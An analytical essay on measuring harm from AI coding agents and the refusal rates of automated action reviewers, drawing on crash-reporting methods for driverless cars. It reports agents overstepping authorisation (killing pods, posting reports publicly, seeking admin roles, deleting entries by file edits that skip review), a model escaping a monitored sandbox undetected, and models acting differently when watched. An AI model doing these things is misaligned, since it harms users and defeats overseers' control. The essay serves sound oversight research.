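Once cars run without a driver in large numbers, analysts can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. But the two groups report different things. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and the order at first covered any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000, and they don't always do so. By one estimate, they failed to report over half of American crashes in 2019, including about a third of the crashes that caused injuries.

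In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made both groups comparable by reading the companies' descriptions of each crash. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

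They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't on public roads, weren't really crashes or happened under manual control, along with two that lacked a usable description. Of the remaining 736, they judged 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable, together 22%.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The other two rows in this table follow from the study's counts:

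| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The same cars look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers or less than a third as dangerous, depending on whether both groups follow the same reporting standard.

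The judgements are subjective, but for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, the researchers would have had to wrongly reject 139 of the 308 crashes they considered too minor, or 45%. Their judgements also fit federal records, which list police involvement for 68% of the crashes they called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. The result doesn't depend much on Waymo having driven more in some cities than in others. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives a difference of 67%.

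The injury results need more careful interpretation. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but 31 of the 64 cars had no occupants who could be injured. The advantage also varied by place, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, where the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. The study excluded motorways, and Teoh and colleagues caution that it provides no evidence about other companies.

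The study also doesn't measure the effect of removing the safety driver, because its human comparison group is ordinary motorists. The researchers found 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in automated cars with a driver on board, but Waymo's mileage data covered only driverless operation, so they could not calculate a crash rate for cars with a driver. The developer of a coding agent would want the equivalent comparison of harm per action with and without human approval, using the same model on the same kind of work.

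Reading every description will become impractical as the number of cars grows. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report damage in standard categories, injuries on the official scale that police use, and monthly mileage by place and by whether anyone was driving. If AI developers recorded harms this way from the start, later researchers wouldn't need to reconstruct severity from written descriptions.

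### Grading agents' sessions on one scale

Anthropic regraded flagged production sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This did for coding agents part of what the insurance institute did for cars. Anthropic used the same severity scale for both groups and didn't count it against the reviewer when a user had ordered the harmful action, such as wiping a database.

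These percentages measure what got past each reviewer. They are the right measure for a user who wants to know which regime leaves less damage, but they don't show how dangerous the agent was, because commands that either reviewer stopped did no harm and so aren't counted.

People's choice of mode is one source of selection, since some users keep manual approval for production work. Another is the flag itself. The insurance institute divided crashes by miles, whereas Anthropic divided harmful sessions by flagged sessions. The result depends on how many harmless sessions Anthropic's safety pipeline also flagged. In this invented example, both regimes are equally dangerous:

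| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,190 | 3,250 |
| **Harmful share of flagged sessions** | **6.3%** | **2.4%** |

The pipeline produces the published percentages even though the true rates are identical, because it flags harmless sessions 2.7 times as often in auto mode. That could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and so contain more actions that might look suspicious, or if the pipeline flags attempts that auto mode went on to block. The bias could equally be in the opposite direction and hide part of auto mode's advantage.

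Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, so the result is less likely to depend on where it drew the line for serious harm. Flagging could still affect the gap, because extra harmless sessions in the denominator would lower auto mode's percentage by the same proportion at every level.

Knowing how many sessions ran in each mode, and how many of them the pipeline flagged, would settle much of this. Anthropic could then divide the number of harms by all sessions, or better, by actions, since one long session can contain as much work as many short ones. It would still need a random sample of unflagged sessions to find harm that the pipeline missed. The grader should also not know which mode a session used, although a transcript full of permission prompts may make that obvious.

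The comparison is modest evidence that auto mode leaves less serious harm than manual approval as people practise it. This is consistent with the experiment on planted commands, where people couldn't choose their own reviewer. The ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 shouldn't serve as a conversion factor.

### Harms that nobody notices

A published count of incidents depends on more than the number of harms:

incidents published = harms × share noticed × share reported

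When nobody monitors an agent, people may notice a different share of the harms it causes. Suppose an agent causes 50 harms a year under manual approval, and users notice 80% of them because they are watching. When it runs unattended, it causes 100 a year, and people notice 30%. If the developer reports every harm it knows about, published incidents fall from 40 to 30 even though harms have doubled.

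Some harms are also much easier to notice than others, and an incident count would mostly pick up the obvious ones. Three actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic show the difference. In the first, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which the company runs its software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Engineers would probably have noticed that quickly. In the second, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site, where it might have stayed for months without anyone inside the company finding out. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control, which does no visible harm until someone misuses it.

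The reports of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI published in 2026 need the same caution. They are good evidence that some kinds of failure can happen, but not of how often they do. The number of reports may rise in a given month because OpenAI's agents misbehaved more often, because it monitored them better, or because it searched old logs more thoroughly. A developer that monitors closely and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

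Legal reporting duties raise the share of harms that companies report, but a company can report only what it has noticed, and may not report all of that. In 2024 the federal road safety agency announced a consent order with Cruise, which had failed to report fully on the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Nearly all the federal crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions, and some companies had redacted the whole text. California's new police notices for traffic violations depend on an officer being there to see the violation.

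A change in the law can also break a data series. In June 2025, the federal order raised its threshold for crash reports closer to the one for human drivers. If the new threshold had matched the insurance institute's standard exactly, the number of crashes in the institute's sample would have fallen by 78%, from 736 to 159, without any change in the cars. California has written the June 2025 requirements into its own rules, so they will still apply there if the federal government withdraws the order.

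A developer can measure the share of harms that people notice by testing its own detection. It could have an agent upload a file of fake credentials to a server that the developer controls, or delete a decoy database, and record whether anyone reports it and how long that takes. The tests should include harms that are hard to notice as well as obvious ones. Repeating them before and after a change in monitoring would show whether a fall in recorded incidents could come from poorer detection. Measuring the delay also matters because recent months look safer than they were until people find the harms that took place in them.

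Some crash researchers count only crashes that people rarely fail to report, such as those with serious injuries or deployed airbags. This makes human and automated drivers easier to compare but leaves far fewer cases. For coding agents, rough equivalents are emergency restores from backup, revoked credentials and rolled-back deployments. These leave records in systems that work the same way whoever approved the action. However, somebody still has to notice the damage before restoring a backup, and a leaked file may never lead to any of these responses.

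## Can an automated reviewer's refusals serve as the new indicator?

An automated reviewer's refusals create a record that continues after people stop answering prompts. The refusals also come before any damage, so a developer doesn't have to wait for someone to notice a problem such as a missing database. For these reasons, a developer might be tempted to chart them in place of the old human refusals.

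### Which actions reach the reviewer

Coding agents do most of their work without review. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Code sorted actions into three tiers. In the first, tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, ran without review, and so did actions that matched the user's narrower allow-rules. In the second, edits to files inside the project also ran without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, went to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

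The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without written reasoning and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the classifier into an approval. They also don't read tool output, which keeps out hostile text from web pages. But without tool output, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that ID or invented it.

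Codex's Auto-review handles only requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI, it usually also reads tool outputs and can run its own read-only checks. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review judged 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The refusal rate in this snapshot is 1% of reviews or 0.07% of actions. The choice of denominator matters when the sandbox changes. OpenAI advises users who get too many mundane reviews to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox. If those exceptions halved reviews to 360 and all 7 refusals remained, the rate per review would rise to 1.9% while the rate per action stayed at 0.07%.

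Published figures use several other units. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer in Cursor, a coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it judges and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. At Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include a refusal. The share of sessions with a refusal rises with session length. If the reviewer refuses 0.2% of actions, the chance of at least one refusal is about 10% in a session with 50 reviewed actions and about 18% in a session with 100. Auto mode lets sessions run longer, so this share could rise even if the agent took no more risks per action.

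### Danger in the form of a file edit

Ji and colleagues tested what goes uncaught when project edits skip review. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. The user's general intention was clear, but the exact targets often were not, and a colleague's job might be listed next to the user's own.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 were file edits that the reviewer never examined, and 51 of those edits affected something the user hadn't authorised. Often the agent couldn't find the usual command, so it opened the file that listed the jobs or stored objects and deleted the entries there. The reviewer might have refused a command to cancel a colleague's job, but deleting the same job from the list produced no refusal. The agent used the most convenient tool, and Ji and colleagues saw no sign that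 it was trying to evade the reviewer.

Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 115 (81%) went through. Of the 91 that the reviewer examined, 64 (70%) went through. Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so they warn against comparing these figures directly with Anthropic's 17% for real sessions. Their test environment also kept its state in project files, where edits took effect immediately. Many real systems don't work like that, although infrastructure managed through configuration files comes close.

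A new model that prefers editing files to running commands would therefore produce fewer refusals without being any safer. Product changes can also shift the number of refusals without any change in safety. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project, which adds reviews. In Code Mode, Claude writes a program that makes several tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once but not the calls inside it, so one review can replace a dozen.

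### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March, Anthropic ran the full reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and reported that it refused 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real dangerous actions, it missed 17%. The 95% interval is about 0.28% to 0.52% for the false alarm rate and about 9% to 30% for the miss rate. The second interval is wide because it is based on only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

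The first stage alone refused 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. If Anthropic had shipped only that stage, the reviewer would have refused the same agent's actions roughly twenty times as often.

The reviewer's sensitivity also depends heavily on the kind of danger:

| Dangerous actions given to Claude Code's reviewer | Number | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 94% |
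| Commands planted among testers' prompts (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | 89% |
| Real misbehaviour in employees' sessions (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 83% |
| Ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 46% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 30% |

These tests used different versions of the reviewer, but that is unlikely to explain most of the range. If users start to give vaguer instructions, the reviewer's average sensitivity will fall, and a smaller share of dangerous actions will show up as refusals.

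OpenAI's headline figure for Codex measures how often Auto-review agrees with users' approvals. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved requests from March 2026. The remaining 0.9% is a rate of disagreement with users, who also approve dangerous commands. Suppose 0.1% of the requests in the sample were dangerous and Auto-review refused 90% of them. Some of the disagreements would then be correct refusals, and the false alarm rate would be about 0.8%. The figure also doesn't give a total refusal rate, because the sample excludes requests that users refused.

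These numbers can also depend on which actions count as dangerous. Auto-review denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injection attacks in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The figure was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with that judgment.

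### Fewer refusals, more catches

Suppose that 0.1% of an agent's actions are dangerous. A person like Anthropic's testers stops 13.6% of them and refuses 3% of all actions, the rate among Claude Code's users. The automated reviewer has the 89% sensitivity from the same experiment and the 0.4% false alarm rate from March. Per 100,000 actions, they produce:

| | Person | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
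| Dangerous actions stopped, out of 100 | 14 | 89 |
| Harmless actions refused | 2,986 | 400 |
| **Total refusals** | **3,000** | **489** |
| **Refusal rate** | **3.0%** | **0.5%** |
| Refusals that stopped something dangerous | 1 in 220 | 1 in 5.5 |

Refusals would fall 84% on the day of the switch, while the number of dangerous actions stopped would rise about 6.5-fold, in line with the earlier conversion factor. Almost all of the fall comes from harmless actions that people used to refuse.

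The example uses one denominator, but the published figures have several. The 3% is a share of permission prompts shown to users. The 0.4% is a share of tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, who may work differently from customers. The two sensitivities are shares of planted commands. Real logs would differ further because auto mode's reviewer doesn't check the edits that manual users had to approve. If 40,000 of the 100,000 actions were harmless project edits, the reviewer would refuse about 329 actions instead of 489. That is 0.55% of the actions it reviewed but 0.33% of all actions.

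### Working back from refusals to danger

A developer who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct for them with the formula from the manual period:

p = (R − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, R is 0.489%, f is 0.4% and s is 89%, which gives

p = (0.489% − 0.4%) / (89% − 0.4%) = 0.1%

This recovers the right answer only because the example's error rates are exactly right. With f at 0.28%, the bottom of its 95% interval, p would be 0.24%. With f at 0.52%, the estimate would be negative, so false alarms alone could account for every refusal. The uncertainty in f therefore allows for between 0 and 240 dangerous actions per 100,000.

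The uncertainty in s matters much less. If sensitivity were anywhere from 70% to 91%, the range implied by the 52 real cases, p would stay between about 0.10% and 0.13%. But because so many refusals are false alarms, a small error in f causes a large error in p. To estimate f to within 0.02 percentage points, a developer would need about 380,000 harmless actions instead of 10,000.

Those actions would also have to be harmless. Anthropic doesn't report how it established that the actions refused in its sample of real traffic were safe. If 0.1% of the 10,000 tool calls had been dangerous, the reviewer would probably have stopped about nine of them, so nine of the roughly 40 refusals counted as false alarms would have been correct. The real f would then be about 0.31%, and using 0.4% in the formula would subtract similar correct refusals from every later month's count.

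The correction can fail altogether when requests are ambiguous. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the reviewer refused 32% of harmless actions and 30% of unauthorised ones. Taken at face value, those rates make s − f negative, so the formula would treat more refusals as a sign of less danger. The difference between 32% and 30% could easily be chance, and Yang and colleagues also found no statistically clear difference between the two refusal rates for Claude Code, Codex or Qwen Code. If s equals f, the refusal rate contains no information about p, however many actions the developer collects.

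The two studies show how misleading the raw rate can be, because Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 requests to later versions of Claude's agent and reviewer:

| Actions examined by Claude Code's reviewer | Ji and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 160 | 76 |
| Unauthorised | 57% | 32% |
| Refused | 31% | 39% |

The newer agent proposed far fewer unauthorised actions, but the reviewer refused a slightly larger share of the actions it examined. The studies labelled actions differently and the samples are small, so the rise in refusals may be chance. Still, the refusal rate alone would have given no reason to think that the agent had improved.

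Checking the refusals themselves is a better approach. If people examined all 489 refusals in the earlier example and confirmed that 89 had stopped something dangerous, the developer could ignore f and calculate

p = confirmed catches / (actions reviewed × s)

which is 89 / (100,000 × 0.89), or again 0.1%. Random variation in the number of catches gives a range of about 0.08% to 0.12%, much narrower than before. At two minutes per refusal, the work would take about 16 hours. The estimate still depends on s, however. With the 30% sensitivity that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests, the same 89 catches would imply that 0.3% of actions were dangerous. The developer would need a separate sensitivity for each broad kind of danger, and the method says nothing about actions that skip review.

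### Every update starts a new series

In 2026 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode by inserting artificial dangerous actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

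If an agent attempted 1,000 such actions both before and after the update, refusals would rise from 880 to 930, which would look like a 6% increase in dangerous behaviour. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't report how the update affected false alarms, which could matter more. At p = 0.1%, the better sensitivity adds only 5 refusals per 100,000 actions, while a rise in f from 0.4% to 0.5% would add 100.

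Replacing the model inside the reviewer can change the series even more. Yang and colleagues sent the same recorded actions to Claude Code's reviewer again, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, in place of Claude Sonnet 5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, entirely because Opus 5.5 declined to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful refusals rose from 23 to 134.

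Technical faults can also cause refusals without a verdict. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action when a check on the company's servers times out on a direct connection, or when a customer's network software cuts off the response. A chart that includes these denials would make a network problem look like a burst of dangerous behaviour, so a developer should count them separately.

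Changes like these are frequent. Claude Code's reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and since version 2.1.302 customers can choose another model. Version 2.1.257 began blocking some attempts to obtain a cloud machine's own credentials, and version 2.1.261 began blocking certain links that carry data to public sharing services. Companies can also add rules or list servers they trust. The daily total therefore combines the decisions of many slightly different reviewers, and it can change because customers upgrade at different speeds. Codex's policy is customisable too, but OpenAI publishes the default one as open source, so outsiders can date changes to it. When Anthropic compared auto mode with Codex in August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could alter the results.

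### Linking one version to the next

Price statisticians deal with a similar problem when they replace the basket of goods behind an inflation index. They price the old and new baskets in the same period and use the ratio to join the two series. This is called chain-linking. A developer could run two versions of the reviewer on the same actions, with only one of them enforcing its decisions, and calculate

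link = new version's refusals / old version's refusals

Suppose the old version refuses 244 of 50,000 actions and the new version refuses 296 of the same actions. The link is 296/244, or 1.21, so the developer divides later refusal rates by 1.21 to express them in the old version's terms. If the next update has a link of 0.90, the developer divides the third version's rates by 1.21 × 0.90, or 1.09.

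Each link has an error, and these errors compound when the links are multiplied into a chain. If the two versions disagree on 140 of the 50,000 actions, the formula for paired counts used earlier for Anthropic's testers gives a standard error of about 4.4%. With one such update a month and independent errors, the standard error after a year is √12 times as large, about 15%. The 95% interval then runs from about a quarter below the estimate to a third above it. If instead every overlap understated its link by 2% for the same reason, the chain would be 22% too low after twelve updates.

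The link also depends on what share of the agent's actions were dangerous during the overlap. The counts of 244 and 296, a link of 1.21, would result if 0.1% of actions were dangerous, sensitivity rose from 88% to 93%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 0.5%. If 1% of actions were dangerous, the same update would give a link of 1.12. It is safer to track s and f separately for each version and apply the correction formula, or to count confirmed catches.

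A fixed reference set keeps errors from accumulating. The developer collects dangerous and harmless actions with agreed labels and tests every version on all of them. It can then compare the twelfth version directly with the first, without going through the ten in between. Each case needs several runs because the reviewer's answers vary. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that Cursor's reviewer allowed six times out of ten and blocked the other four. Such splits usually meant that the policy or the instructions were too vague.

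But a reference set becomes outdated. Gomes and McPeak started with about 12 hours of internal sessions, which yielded 6,122 labelled examples, and added artificial dangerous cases. When they changed the kinds of behaviour the reviewer should recognise, they had to relabel or rebuild the set to avoid testing the new reviewer against an old definition of danger. A developer that wants continuity could keep both sets of labels for a while and publish results under each, as health statisticians do when they code the same death certificates twice.

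The actions in a reference set also become outdated. A set from a year when agents mostly fixed bugs contains few deployments, so it would miss a drop in the reviewer's sensitivity on them. Familiarity is also a risk, as with the airports' fake threats. Once a developer has fixed the reviewer's failures on a reference set, later scores on that set will overstate the reviewer's performance. Apollo's secret attacks avoided this problem because Anthropic couldn't tune the reviewer on them.

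Replacing part of the set at regular intervals would limit both problems. For example, the developer could retire a fifth of the cases each quarter and run the current and previous versions on both the outgoing and incoming cases. This brings back a chain that accumulates error, but the chain has four links a year instead of one for every update. Live overlaps remain useful because they contain whatever agents are doing now.

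If the developer still has the old actions, it can avoid links by re-scoring old logs with the newest version. *Soei* (2026) describes this for a related task. Its classifier used rules to decide whether a coding agent had really checked its work, and the rules went through four versions. The researchers reran every version on the whole collection and corrected the final estimate for the classifier's measured errors. For each version, the first author examined 30 randomly chosen episodes without knowing the classifier's label. These checks exposed mistakes in both directions, including some by the author, who had at first overlooked an agent's simple tests because they didn't look like tests. Thirty cases can reveal a faulty rule but are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the classifier labeled 27 correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

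### The agent responds to the reviewer

The correction formula treats each action as independent, but a refusal changes what the agent does next. Ji and colleagues saw Claude Code retry refused restart commands one service at a time, which inflated the counts of both actions and false alarms. If the reviewer refuses a request to restart five services together, then refuses two more requests when the agent tries two of those services separately, the log contains three refusals for one intention. At that point Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user.

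The number of refusals also depends on when the system stops the agent. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached its limit of blocks, but according to its current documentation, the agent now keeps working. An agent that repeats forbidden actions could therefore produce many more refusals now than in March. Counting only the first refusal for each goal would help, though a person or another model would have to decide which actions belong to the same goal.

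Users can also lower the refusal rate by writing clearer requests. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating exactly what the agent could change, such as only development files belonging to a particular person. They then reran all the tasks, and none of the three products' agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Claude Code's reviewer had a total refusal rate of 39% before the change, and afterwards it still wrongly refused about 6% of authorised actions. Both the danger and the refusals fell because the requests were clearer, not because the model was safer.

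An agent might instead learn which actions the reviewer tends to refuse. Training agents to avoid refusals could reward them for finding safer methods, but also for finding dangerous ones that the reviewer misses. OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not review actions.

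The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

One of the tests measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarises the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. It declined to take part in 64%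 of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

Sensitivity therefore depends on both the reviewer and the agent. Suppose one agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and the reviewer stops 89. Its successor attempts 150, but in ways the reviewer recognises only half the time. Refusals fall from 89 to 75, while the dangerous actions that get through rise from 11 to 75. A reference set made of the first agent's actions would still show a sensitivity of 89%, so the developer needs to add dangerous actions from each new agent to the set.

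Collecting those actions in tests is difficult because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether a monitor was present. Anthropic looks for such suspicion inside its models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes its results. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, so nobody can correct for it.

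Refusals from ordinary work have an advantage here because the agent has less reason to suspect a test. It may still know that something reviews its actions, and be more careful or more evasive as a result. A developer could check this by telling a random half of its agents about the reviewer, keeping the reviewer on for both groups, and comparing how often agents in each group attempt something dangerous before their first refusal. The comparison has to stop at the first refusal because it reveals the reviewer to the agent. Even before that, a model whose training data describes auto mode may assume a reviewer is present without being told.
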